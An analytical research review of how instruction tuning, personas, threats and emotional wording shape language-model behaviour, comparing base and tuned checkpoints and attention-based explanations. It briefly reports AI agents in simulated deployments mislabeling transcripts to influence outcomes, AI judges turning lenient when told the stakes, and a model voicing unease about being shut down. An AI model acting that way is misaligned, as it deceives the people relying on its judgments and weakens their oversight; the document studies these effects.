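Instruction tuning changes how strongly a model responds to roles and to pressure, but most of this sensitivity seems to exist in the base model already. The best evidence comes from experiments on opinions and choices that gave the same persona prompts to models before and after tuning. No published experiment seems to have tested threats this way, or to have traced a role's effect on accuracy through the stages of training.

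### What the tuning account claims

According to the tuning explanation, stakes and roles trigger habits that developers rewarded during instruction tuning. These habits are often useful, since a question about chest pain should get a more cautious reply than one about lunch. But adding "lives depend on this" to an exam question triggers the habit whether or not it improves the answer. Such a habit could explain why AI judges are more lenient when the prompt describes the consequences of their verdicts.

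Instruction tuning could have created these habits, or it could have kept and strengthened reactions that the base model learned from ordinary writing. In the second case, the character account could still correctly explain where the reactions came from.

### Expert personas in the PRISM study

The main evidence for the tuning account comes from *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026), the PRISM study, named after a training method it also proposes. The researchers tested six models with 12 personas. Eight were experts, such as a mathematician or a software engineer, and the other four were a critic, a safety monitor, a helpful assistant and a compliant assistant. Each persona came in three lengths. The shortest was about five tokens ("You are a mathematician"), and the longest used about 150 to describe the expert's knowledge and working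 habits.

On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest personas and 66.3% with the longest. Another model also graded answers to 80 open-ended questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The longest personas raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information from text and 0.60 for science questions, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding. The long safety monitor persona raised the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9% on JailbreakBench, a set of attempts to get harmful answers out of a model.

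Hu and colleagues conclude that personas help with what tuning teaches, such as format, tone and refusal, and interfere with what pretraining teaches, such as facts. However, the headline figures seem to describe a single model, Qwen2.5 7B. Its MMLU score without a persona is 71.7% in the full results, whereas the five models listed there average only 61%. The three ordinary chat models in those results responded quite differently when the persona matched the task:

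| Model | MMLU accuracy | Open-ended score | Refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 59.8% → 58.4% | 8.74 → 7.16 | 85.5% → 87.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7% → 69.0% | 7.56 → 7.53 | 60.3% → 67.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% → 46.3% | 7.23 → 7.46 | 52.9% → 62.0% |

The researchers rank these models by how far their developers optimized them for system prompts, with Mistral lowest and Llama highest. The loss on MMLU and the gain in refusals both increase in that order, as we would expect if instruction tuning produces the effects. The open-ended scores don't follow that order, since Mistral lost the most.

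Three models would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. Different companies trained them on different text, so they differ in many ways besides tuning. The ranking relies partly on whether a model's chat format includes a default system prompt, which is a rough measure of tuning. Mistral already refused most harmful requests, so its refusal rate had less room to rise.

Llama's large drop in accuracy on MMLU is also suspicious. In the social sciences, its accuracy fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is worse than guessing among four options. The study had no social scientist persona, so the researchers used the helpful assistant for those questions. The same persona lowered accuracy by only 6 points on another group of subjects. The researchers scored the model by comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D, and a model that always favored one letter would score about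 22%. The persona may therefore have disturbed how Llama chose a letter without affecting its knowledge of the social sciences.

The increase in refusals is easier to believe but less informative. JailbreakBench contributed only 79 requests, so the gain of 17.7 percentage points amounts to 14 more refusals. The tested model also judged which replies were refusals. The long safety persona includes an instruction to maintain "firm boundaries against genuinely harmful content", and a model that follows instructions would refuse more often after reading that, whatever character it was simulating.

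### Did personas switch on an instruction-following mode?

Hu and colleagues suggest that the loss on MMLU may occur because a persona activates the model's "instruction-following mode" at the expense of factual recall. They didn't look for such a mode in the model's activations. Their finding that longer personas do more damage doesn't establish this explanation either, because they had no control of equal length without a persona.

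Their results for two *reasoning-distilled* models, which were trained on reasoning written by a stronger model (here DeepSeek-R1), fit the tuning account better. Averaged over all 12 personas and both models, scores rose by about 0.7 for reasoning, 0.8 for coding and 0.4 for science. The researchers attribute these gains to the distillation data, which consisted mostly of those kinds of work. The persona's expertise in the task made little difference. The character account doesn't predict that a storyteller persona would improve a model's code, whereas a learned habit of reasoning at length after any detailed prompt could explain it.

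Math doesn't fit this explanation well, though. It should benefit from written reasoning as much as any subject, but the math score rose by 0.65 in one model and fell by 1.15 in the other. Each category has only ten questions, so a few answers could account for much of these changes.

The two models refused almost no harmful requests under any persona, and Hu and colleagues conclude that personas can only amplify behaviors that survived training. That may well be true of refusals, but the researchers cut replies off after 256 tokens. A reasoning model may still be working toward its answer at that point, so the test could have missed later refusals.

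### The same personas before and after tuning

*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of the same models, which removes most of the differences that make the PRISM results hard to interpret. The study used seven pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Tülu families. The personas covered 57 attributes, such as age, religion and risk tolerance, and the questions asked for an opinion, a decision or a social judgment. Four worked examples came before each question so that even the base models would answer A or B.

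For each question and persona, the researchers calculated the log odds of answering A:

z = log p(A) − log p(B)

The effect of an attribute is the difference in z between two versions of it. Suppose a base model chooses a risky option 80% of the time in the role of a risk-taker and 50% of the time in the role of a cautious person. The effect is log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.5/0.5), or 1.39. If tuning raises the 80% to 90% and leaves the 50% unchanged, the effect becomes 2.20, which is 1.6 times as large.

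They then asked how well the base model's effects predict the tuned model's effects. With x as an effect before tuning and y as the same effect afterward, they fitted a single multiplier g on 181 questions and tested it on 45 new ones:

Q² = 1 − Σ(y − gx)² / Σy²

A perfect prediction gives a Q² of 1, and predicting that personas have no effect gives 0. Q² was between 0.62 and 0.79 in all seven pairs. It would have been close to 0 if tuning had created the effects from nothing, because the base model would not have helped predict them. Persona effects generally kept their direction after tuning, but their average size ranged from 0.76 to 4.96 times that in the base model.

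Some of this agreement may reflect common sense about people more than inheritance from a particular base model. Any competent model playing a risk-taker will probably choose the risky option more often. Zhou and colleagues also predicted each tuned model's effects from those of the other tuned models, with a median Q² of 0.47. Predictions from a model's own base version were significantly better in 40 of 42 comparisons, so the base version carries extra information, but much of what it predicts is common to all of these models.

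Persona effects can grow after tuning because the model has become more decisive about everything. Doubling all of its log odds, for example, would double every persona effect without making the model more sensitive to personas in particular. But a general increase like this can't produce uneven changes. In OLMo-3, the first stage of tuning strengthened the effect for 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but weakened the effect of gender in all three question types.

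### Which stage of tuning matters?

Three of the model families have public checkpoints from each stage of tuning, which allows the most direct test of when persona effects change. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns to imitate example replies. In *direct preference optimization*, or DPO, it learns from pairs of replies to favor the better one. The figures below are Q² values for predicting each checkpoint's persona effects from those of the checkpoint before it, again with one multiplier:

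| Model | Base to supervised | Supervised to DPO | DPO to final |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| OLMo-3 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Tülu-3 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Most of the reshaping of the effects happened during supervised fine-tuning. DPO mainly changed their overall strength, making them 1.8 times as large in OLMo-3. The final stage changed very little. This is roughly what we would expect if example replies teach a model which attributes to take into account, and preference training then makes it respond more strongly to all of them. Zhou and colleagues didn't test that explanation, and they say their experiments don't identify a mechanism.

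Their questions have no correct answers, so the results can't show whether tuning is responsible for the small changes in accuracy that expert roles cause. A multiplier also can't account for an effect that is absent before tuning, because any multiple of zero is zero. Any such effects would be part of the 21% to 38% that the prediction leaves unexplained.

A base model may have learned some chatbot behavior before instruction tuning if its training data included many conversations with chatbots. When researchers asked the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 how it felt about being replaced, it described itself as an AI assistant created by Anthropic.

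### A narrower default

Tuning also changes how a model answers when the prompt assigns no role. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo-3 7B checkpoints 1,652 personal situations and had another model classify the advice. The base model took a supportive, comforting approach in 26.9% of its replies. That share rose to 70.2% after supervised fine-tuning and 78.2% after DPO, then fell to 74.0% in the final model.

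The tuned model could still take other approaches. It produced a constructive challenge at least once in six attempts in only 7.9% of the situations where a person had challenged the advice-seeker. When the prompt included guidance drawn from the person's reply, the rate was about 22%, roughly three times the rate without guidance in the same situations. Tuning had made constructive challenges rare without removing them, as we would expect if tuning selects from approaches the model already had.

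The base model's approaches were varied but poorly chosen. They matched people's approaches only slightly more often than chance would predict, and the final model's did no better. Tuning replaced this mixture with a single default, so a role prompt has to move a tuned model away from that default. This could be one reason roles change tone so visibly.

### Does tuning teach models to react to pressure?

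The closest comparison for stated stakes is repeated rejection. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models tasks, some of them impossible, and kept telling them that their answers were wrong. Gemma 3 27B gave highly distressed replies, such as "I give up" or pages of apology, in more than 70% of eight-turn conversations. The figure was below 1% for the models outside the Gemma and Gemini families.

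To compare base models with tuned ones, the researchers took 20 of Gemma's distressed replies, cut each short, and paraphrased what remained so that Gemma's style wouldn't give it an advantage. Base and tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo then continued the same fragments. Another model rated the frustration in each continuation from 0 to 10, with 5 or more counting as high.

The base models were broadly similar. On text questions, 5% of Qwen's continuations were highly frustrated, compared with 8% of Gemma's and 14% of OLMo's. Tuning made the families differ more. From neutral fragments of the numeric tasks, the tuned Gemma produced highly frustrated continuations 6% of the time, compared with 2% for its base model, while the tuned Qwen and OLMo never did. Pretraining apparently gave all three the ability to continue like a frustrated person, and each developer's tuning strengthened or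 suppressed it.

Further training with DPO on only 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies to number puzzles reduced the average rate of high frustration across the researchers' tests from 35% to 0.3%. Frustration also fell on factual questions and with hostile users, though the training pairs included neither. A habit tied to the exact wording of the puzzles wouldn't have transferred so widely. Retraining only the layers from 40 onward barely reduced distress, but retraining layers 30 to 35 worked almost as well as retraining all layers. The training therefore seems to have changed more than the final choice of words.

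These experiments measured expressed distress but didn't test whether distress made the answers worse. The calmer Gemma scored no lower than the original on mathematics and science benchmarks, but those benchmarks didn't put either model under pressure. Soligo and colleagues had no access to checkpoints from partway through Gemma's tuning, so they couldn't identify which part of the tuning had increased the distress.

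### Training a model to be warm

Developers' tuning differs in many ways at once, so a stronger test is to add one kind of tuning and see whether sensitivity to the prompt changes. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) did this with five models, including Llama 70B and GPT-4o. The researchers rewrote the replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer without changing their content, then trained each model on the rewritten replies. The models then answered factual and medical questions. Some of the questions had an added statement about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the model, or the importance of the answer.

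Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on plain questions and by 7.41 points on questions with statements about importance, so it made the models no more sensitive to stakes. But the result for stakes averages over statements of high and low importance, which could have had opposite effects that canceled out. With emotional statements, the increase was 8.87 points. Sadness had the largest effect, with an increase of 11.9 points, compared with 6.8 for plain questions in the same analysis.

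Two models given the same training with cold, concise replies did nearly as well as before, or better, so the extra errors came from the warm style rather than from further training. The warm models mostly kept their scores on MMLU and grade-school math. They apparently still had the knowledge but used it less reliably in some conversations.

This shows that tuning can increase the effect of an emotional message on accuracy. It doesn't favor a narrow version of the tuning account, because the rewritten replies were meant to keep the original content and so shouldn't have rewarded wrong answers. The models learned a warmer manner and became less accurate with sad users, much as a kind person might soften the truth for an unhappy friend. When Ibrahim and colleagues used a system prompt to ask two models for warmth, the effect was similar but weaker and less consistent. That would make sense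 if the training and the prompt both brought out the same character.

### Claude's emotion activations before and after tuning

If tuning taught Claude a special reaction to threatening or emotional prompts, it should have changed Claude's activations most on those prompts. Sofroniew and colleagues checked this by comparing the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the final one. They measured how active each emotion vector was just before the Assistant's reply, for neutral questions and for emotionally difficult prompts, such as a message from a user who has stopped talking to friends.

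The base and final models had similar activations, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on difficult ones. The base model's activations therefore account for about 69% and 45% of the variation in the final model's. Tuning made the Assistant more brooding, reflective and gloomy, and less playful, enthusiastic and spiteful. These changes were larger on difficult prompts but followed nearly the same pattern as on neutral ones, with a correlation of 0.90. Tuning seems to have shifted Claude's general mood more than it taught Claude a separate response to distressing text.

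The closest this comparison came to a threat of shutdown was a question about being retired. After tuning, the "brooding" vector was much more active on that question, and the "self-confident" and "cheerful" vectors were less active. The base model answered that it had no strong fear of being shut down, while the final model described obsolescence as somewhat unsettling. Tuning can therefore make a model sound more troubled by a threat, even if its developers never rewarded it for fear.

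The comparison may overstate how much the two versions have in common. The vectors came from the final model's own stories, so they would miss any emotion that the base model represents differently. The comparison also covers only what the activations contain, and the base model might use the same information differently. The researchers found that the two versions had similar preferences among tasks, except that the final one liked harmful tasks less. So at least some of the connection between emotions and choices probably predates tuning, as part of the Assistant Axis does.

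### When an effect appears only after tuning

An effect may originate in a base model even if the base model doesn't show it. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied 32 cognitive biases, including sensitivity to gain and loss wording. They scored each bias from −1 to 1 by comparing prompts that contained a biasing element with matched controls.

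Some biases were almost absent before tuning. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. On one measure of it, the base versions of OLMo 7B and T5 11B scored 0.04 and −0.03, respectively. After their usual tuning, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. These scores alone suggest that tuning created the bias.

The researchers then swapped the tuning data, training each base model on the examples normally used to tune the other. They repeated every combination with three random seeds. Models that shared a base had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared tuning data, and the same was true of publicly available versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. Pretraining had left a tendency that became visible only once the models could follow the task. But OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, so "pretraining" here covers everything about a model before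 tuning.

A similar swap would test the tuning account for stakes. Researchers could tune two copies of one base model, one on a normal set of examples and the other on the same set without urgent or threatening requests, then give both copies exam questions with either a threat or a neutral sentence of equal length. If the account is right, the threat should have much less effect on the copy tuned without those requests. Itzhak and colleagues' results suggest that the two copies would react in much the same way, but those results concern cognitive biases, and threats could work differently.

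For roles, the evidence suggests that instruction tuning selects and amplifies effects already present in the base model rather than creating them, at least where the outcome is a choice or a writing style. Refusals are the most likely exception. People seldom answer a question by explaining that their principles forbid it, so a base model has few examples to learn from, and developers train chat models to refuse. When a persona or a dangerous-sounding request makes a model refuse more often, tuning probably produced most of that behavior.

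## Is it the conspicuous words rather than their meaning?

Conspicuous words draw a model's attention, but attention alone seems to explain few of the effects of stakes and roles. In the most direct test so far, a scrambled message drew more attention than the same words in their normal order, yet only the ordered message changed what the model did. Rewording the same information can still change a model's answer, but most of those changes go in a consistent direction, so the model is probably responding to what the words emphasize as well as to how much they stand out.

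### How an added sentence takes attention from a question

When a model processes position i, an attention head compares a query vector q from that position with a key vector k from each position j up to that point. This gives a score for each position, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

Here d is the dimension of the vectors, and the sum covers all the positions the head can attend to. The head then adds up the value vectors v_j, each multiplied by its weight a_ij.

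Because the weights add up to 1, any added text takes some attention away from the rest. Suppose a question has 100 tokens with equal scores, and a user adds a 20-token threat whose tokens each score one unit higher. The threat's share of this head's attention is

20e / (20e + 100) ≈ 54.4 / 154.4 ≈ 35%

A neutral sentence of the same length, with the same scores as the question, would take 17%, so about half of the diversion comes from adding any text at all. This is another reason to use a matched control. If the threat scored two units higher than the question, it would take 60%.

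How this affects the answer depends on the threat's value vectors. Softmax leaves the relative weights of the question's tokens unchanged, so the head's new output is 65% of its old output plus 35% of the threat's contribution. Suppose the old output added 2 points to the right answer's logit and 1 point to a wrong answer's. If the threat contributes nothing relevant, these become 1.3 and 0.65, so the right answer still leads, but by less. Now suppose the threat's tokens would add 2 points to the wrong answer's logit if they had all of the head's attention. At 35% they add 0.7, which raises the wrong answer to 1.35, above the right answer's 1.3.

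Diverting a head's attention from the question to the threat could also improve accuracy, because the threat's tokens might carry a signal that the task calls for care, or because the head might have been copying something misleading from the question. The diversion may often have no effect, since other heads supply the same information and later layers rescale their inputs. We therefore can't predict from a head's attention to a threat whether accuracy will rise or fall. If the threat's content made no difference, the threat could act mainly by weakening what the head takes from the question, so the salience account explains losses in accuracy more easily than gains.

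### Evidence that emotional words draw attention

The earliest evidence for the salience account comes from the 2023 EmotionPrompt study. To find out why emotional sentences might help, Li and colleagues measured how much each word of a prompt contributed to the output of Flan-T5-Large, a relatively small open model. They measured this by the size of the gradient, which is how strongly the output would respond to a small change in the word's vector. On a task about movie reviews, adding emotional sentences often increased the measured contribution of the original instruction. Positive words such as "success" and "confidence" made up more than half of the contribution on four of eight tasks.

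Li and colleagues took this to explain why the emotional sentences improve performance, but the sentences mostly didn't improve Flan-T5-Large's performance. With them, its average score on the Instruction Induction tasks fell from 25.25 to 22.93, and its BIG-Bench score fell from 4.66 to 2.63. It gained slightly only when the prompt also included worked examples. A large gradient shows that a word affects the output, but not whether it makes the output better.

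"Confidence" is also a doubtful example of an emotional word, because it comes from a request for a confidence score. The analysis had no neutral sentences of matching length, so we can't tell whether emotional words contributed more than other added words would have.

Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2026) looked at attention directly in *Emotion is Not Just a Label*. They collected passages from old public-domain books, sorted them into nine emotional tones, and had language models write 1,600 factual questions about the passages in each tone. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 48% of the questions about neutral passages, 39% of those about excited or sarcastic passages, and 31% of those about angry passages.

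Attention patterns differed with tone. Attention was most spread out in excited passages and more concentrated on nearby words in sad ones. A classifier that used only measurements of attention identified a passage's tone 86% of the time. Another predicted whether the model would answer correctly, with an AUROC of 0.75. The model tended to be right when attention from the words of the answer was concentrated on a few other words.

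These correlations come from comparing different passages, which differed in more than tone. The neutral ones averaged 177 words, while the averages for the other tones were between 44 and 77. Length alone changes how far attention can spread, so it probably helped the classifier recognize neutral passages. Length doesn't easily explain the higher accuracy on them, since an answer is usually harder to find in a longer passage.

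The difficulty of the questions may explain part of the accuracy gap. When people answered a sample of the questions, most chose the expected answer on 47% of the neutral questions but only 37% of those about angry passages. But most chose it on 49% of the questions about fearful passages, where Llama scored only 34%, so difficulty doesn't explain the gap for fear. It may also be that finding the correct answer causes a model to concentrate its attention, rather than the reverse.

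Reichman and colleagues then tried to reduce the influence of tone through training. They rewrote passages in different emotional tones while keeping the facts the same, and trained models to keep the non-emotional part of their activations similar across versions. A Llama model trained this way on neutral questions reached 37.7% accuracy on the emotional dataset, compared with 35.2% after ordinary training. If tone were the main reason for the gap of 9 to 17 points between neutral and emotional passages, we might expect a larger gain. But the training may have removed only some of tone's influence.

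### Prompts that look like nonsense

Text can change a model's behavior even when it makes no sense to a person. Strings of slashes, for example, slightly improved one math model's scores. In *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026), Saini, Tang and Liu searched for short prompts that reduce unwanted traits, including sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion a user states.

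They first computed a difference-of-means direction v for sycophancy. One version of their search then started from eight random tokens and repeatedly replaced one token with another that moved the model's activations away from v. It tried to maximize

f(t) = −⟨e(t), v⟩ / ‖e(t)‖

where e(t) is the activation at the last token of the text t. A second term favored text that the model itself found likely. After 1,000 rounds, the search had produced fragments such as "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher,".

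Without an added prompt, Llama 3.1 8B preferred the sycophantic answer in 72% of cases. Manually written instructions, such as one to answer honestly, lowered the rate only to 70.5%, while the best fragments lowered it to 50%. In Qwen2.5 7B, the rate fell from 86% to about 50%.

Salience alone doesn't seem to explain this result, even though the fragments have nothing to do with honesty or flattery. When the researchers ran the same search with a random direction in place of v, Llama's rate was 74%, so strange text wasn't enough. The fragments worked only when the search had chosen them for their effect on a representation of the trait. A phrase that is nonsense to us can therefore change a model's activations much as a meaningful instruction would.

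However, a rate of 50% doesn't show that the model had become more honest, because guessing between the test's two answers would also score 50%. Saini and colleagues found that some prompts worked partly by containing the letter of the other answer, which the model tended to copy. They also checked that the prompts hardly changed how well Llama predicted ordinary text, but this doesn't show whether it was still weighing the user's opinion against the facts. Asking it questions with clear answers, with and without the fragments, would be more informative.

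Larger amounts of meaningless text don't necessarily distract a model. On 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly kept its accuracy despite distractions that ranged from a threat of being fired to a prefix of 10,000 letters. Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model, lost accuracy only when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. Writing out its reasoning lets a model attend to the threat many more times, which would fit the salience account, but it also gives a simulated character more room to react.

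### The same words in a different order

An experiment to separate conspicuousness from meaning should keep the words without preserving the message. Santana and Vico (2026) did this with Qwen3.5-4B in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*. They gave the model 50 tasks and a command-line tool that always returned an error. Once the model had failed at least five times and its next-token predictions had become unusually uncertain, they inserted a user message.

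One supportive message acknowledged the difficulty, told the model that it had done nothing wrong, and added "You can stop if you want, or try something different." Another used the same words in random order, beginning "tool and difficulty or you doing different". A third rephrased the supportive message as an impersonal system notice. Two technical messages suggested a possible cause and recommended another approach. In a sixth condition, the model received no message.

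The researchers measured how often the model gave up, and how much of its attention went to the message as it continued:

| Message | Words | Share of attention | Attempts per task | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 33.2 | 8% |
| Technical, impersonal | 24 | 0.25 | 33.4 | 8% |
| Technical, first person | 30 | 0.30 | 32.7 | 12% |
| Supportive, first person | 36 | 0.43 | 26.7 | 36% |
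| Supportive, impersonal | 42 | 0.47 | 31.0 | 14% |
| Supportive, first person, scrambled | 36 | 0.55 | 33.3 | 8% |

The scrambled message drew the most attention, but the model behaved as it did with no message. The ordered message drew less attention but made the model give up in 18 of 50 tasks instead of 4. This is strong evidence against the simple form of the salience account, which predicts that the effect will largely survive scrambling.

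Santana and Vico conclude that attention depends on how surprising the words are. Length explains part of the order in the table, because a longer message has more tokens to receive attention. According to the softmax formula, the ratio of a message's share of attention to the share of everything else should grow in proportion to the message's length. Dividing that ratio by the number of words gives about 0.014 for both technical messages, 0.021 for both supportive ones, and 0.034 for the scrambled one. This correction is rough, since some words are several tokens long and the figures are averages over many heads. But it suggests that first-person phrasing did not change the attention per word, while scrambling the words increased it considerably.

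The researchers also state that attention is neither necessary nor sufficient for the change in behavior. The scrambled message shows that it isn't sufficient. The experiment can't show that it's unnecessary, because the supportive message that worked still received 43% of the measured attention. To test whether attention is necessary, they would have to lower the attention to this message and see whether the model still gave up.

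The measurement is limited because the researchers read attention weights from only one of the model's 32 layers, the last of the 8 that use ordinary attention. The other 24 use a simplified form. In models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, information about a role moves to later positions mainly in the middle layers, so the message may have had its main influence well before the measured layer. But the difference in behavior doesn't depend on this measurement.

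A simple explanation for the difference is that the ordered message gave the model permission to stop. The scrambled message contained the words "stop", "can" and "want" but no longer gave that permission, and the technical messages encouraged the model to keep trying. The experiment therefore shows that the message's meaning matters, but not that kindness or reassurance had any effect. A message with only the permission would test whether permission alone explains the difference.

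Permission can't be the whole explanation, because the model also learned from the impersonal version that it could stop, yet it gave up in only 14% of the tasks. Santana and Vico suggest that being addressed by someone in particular makes the difference, though they acknowledge that "You can stop if you want" is also a more direct permission than a notice about an available option. Either way, two messages with nearly the same information had quite different effects, so the wording mattered beyond the facts it conveyed.

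They also applied probes for eight emotions to the model's activations. The average score for "resigned" was 1.20 after the ordered first-person message, 1.24 after its impersonal version, 0.49 after the scrambled one, and 0.63 after the impersonal technical message. The word order therefore changed what the model represented as well as what it did. But the model gave up far less after the impersonal version than after the first-person one, even though the scores were nearly the same, which again shows that an emotion probe can be a poor guide to behavior. The researchers had trained these probes on short stories, so the scores may also mean something different in a coding task.

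These results may not apply to accuracy. Permission to stop is directly relevant to a model's choice to give up. But a scrambled threat might still cause algebra mistakes by drawing the model's attention away from the numbers, even if it couldn't make the model stop. The experiment also used one small model and one random order of the words. Researchers could run the same comparison on exam questions with several scrambled versions of a threat.

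### Changing the meaning while keeping the words conspicuous

If the meaning of stated stakes matters, reversing a consequence should change behavior even when the new wording is just as conspicuous. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated deployments in which AI agents mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened afterward. According to Margolin, reversing the stated consequence of the task cut one model's mislabeling from 74.4% to 3.3%.

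Conspicuous wording can't easily explain this large difference, because both versions describe a consequence. The model must have represented which outcome its labels would lead to. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios in which models misbehave, and often tailored the details to the models they were testing. The 74.4% is therefore not a typical rate, and almost any change to such a scenario would probably lower it somewhat. But a drop of 71 points is much larger than that selection would plausibly cause.

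Margolin's own trading simulation is a closer comparison of wording. In the first request, the loss and gain versions each added an eight-word sentence: "If it stays up here, we're both underwater" for loss and "If it drops, we both come out ahead" for gain. In a statistical model of the four versions with added text, loss wording made the trader 15 percentage points more likely to go along than gain wording did.

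The contrast was even larger in what the trader wrote. On days when the banks only chatted, it agreed to 80% of UBS's proposals with loss wording, 20% with neutral wording and 13% with gain wording. If any added sentence raised agreement just by drawing attention, gain wording should have raised it too. Margolin chose this measure only after running the simulations. "Underwater" may also be somewhat more striking than "ahead", but that difference is unlikely to explain the 67-point gap between loss and gain wording.

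A change to a prompt can affect a model even if it adds no emotional words. For example, a fear vector in Claude became more active when the stated dose of Tylenol was larger. Conspicuous words are a more plausible explanation for why Gemini answered the shutdown email instead of the exam question, though Gemini had to recognize the text as an email to reply to it.

Some models respond to stakes regardless of which way the stakes should push them. The AI judges, for example, became more lenient even when given reasons to be stricter. A learned reaction to any mention of consequences could explain this, or a character that dislikes harming the model under review. Salience alone doesn't explain why distraction would make a judge lenient instead of erratic.

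### Changing the wording while keeping the information

"Salience" can also mean emphasis, which is easy to confuse with attention weights. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, use the word for the way a prompt makes certain information central to a task. They gave models a claim and a fixed set of evidence, and changed only whether the instruction stressed confirming or contradicting evidence. In another experiment, they asked models whether one sentence follows from another and varied which relation the prompt emphasized. The prompts changed both what the models concluded and which evidence they used.

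For the second experiment, they measured the direction of the change for each possible label c:

shift_c = P(c | prompt that emphasizes c) − P(c | neutral prompt)

If a model chooses "contradiction" 30% of the time with a neutral prompt and 45% of the time with one that emphasizes contradictions, the shift is 15 points. The direction of such shifts can also help us interpret other experiments on wording. If the words only distract the model, its errors should go in many directions, but if they add emphasis, its answers should move toward whatever the prompt stresses.

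Changes in response to gain and loss wording mostly follow the wording's meaning. When Zhang and colleagues expressed the same probability as a gain or as a loss, the recommendation changed in 2,153 of 6,644 matched groups. Of these changes, 1,301 went from "uncertain" with the gain wording to "no" with the loss wording, and 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain", so about 92% were toward greater caution with the loss wording. People who didn't know which wording had produced a reply also rated the replies to loss wording as presenting more risk, with an average of 3.51 on a five-point scale compared with 3.24 for gain wording.

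Both versions gave the same information, so a model that used only the stated probabilities would not have changed its recommendation. The presentation must have mattered, and part of the effect may come from the size of the number printed beside the bad outcome. When the chance of success was 20%, the loss version mentioned an 80% chance of not succeeding, and it raised the models' own ratings of risk by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. The increase was 0.11 points when the chance of success was 80% and the loss version mentioned a 20% chance of not succeeding.

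In a follow-up with three models, converting the probabilities to a standard form reduced the rate of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 6.7%. The wording changed 63% of GPT-4o-mini's recommendations but only 22% of Qwen3-VL-235B's.

Wang and Zhang found a larger effect in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026). They gave 82 models two versions of a problem in which everyone votes for A or B. Anyone who chooses A survives, while anyone who chooses B dies unless enough others choose B too. In the first version, they told the model that it would survive if it chose A. In the second, they described what would happen to the group, including that everyone would survive if a majority chose B. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first version and 68.8% with the second.

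The versions differed in whose survival the prompt emphasized, but each used "survive" once and "die" once, so differences in the number of alarming words can't explain the result. Each model answered each version 20 times with little randomness, so many of the 1,640 answers per version were probably near-repeats. Even so, the share of B answers rose in all 11 model families, from 25% to 35% for DeepSeek and from 0% to 100% for Mistral.

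Wang and Zhang call the two versions logically equivalent, but the second omits what happens to people who choose A if A wins. A reader can infer that they survive, but the first version guarantees it explicitly. Some models may have chosen B because they didn't make that inference, and stating the guarantee in both versions would show how many.

A sensible voter could also have good reason to answer the two versions of this problem differently. Whether B is safe depends on how other people vote, and they presumably read the same text. If a description of the group's survival makes others more likely to choose B, B becomes safer for the model too. This doesn't apply to the gain and loss experiment, because the chance that a treatment succeeds doesn't depend on how a doctor phrases it.

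### Separating attention from content

Reducing attention to a threat and seeing whether its effect disappears is a weak test of the salience account. The threat can influence later positions only through attention, so reducing attention also blocks the threat's meaning, and the effect would shrink whichever explanation is correct.

Researchers could get around this problem by exchanging keys and values separately, because a token's key sets how much attention it receives and its value sets what it passes on. Sun and colleagues replaced both together in the persona experiment with the nurse and Priya. To study a threat, researchers could run a question once with the threat and once with a neutral sentence of the same length in tokens, then exchange only the keys or only the values at that sentence's positions.

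Added text with the threat's keys and the neutral sentence's values would draw about as much attention as a threat but pass on neutral information. If this changed the model's accuracy as much as the full threat does, the salience account would explain that effect. If only the threat's values changed accuracy, the content of the threat would be responsible. Mismatched keys and values could also disturb the model by themselves, so the researchers would need to make the same swap between two neutral sentences and subtract any effect.
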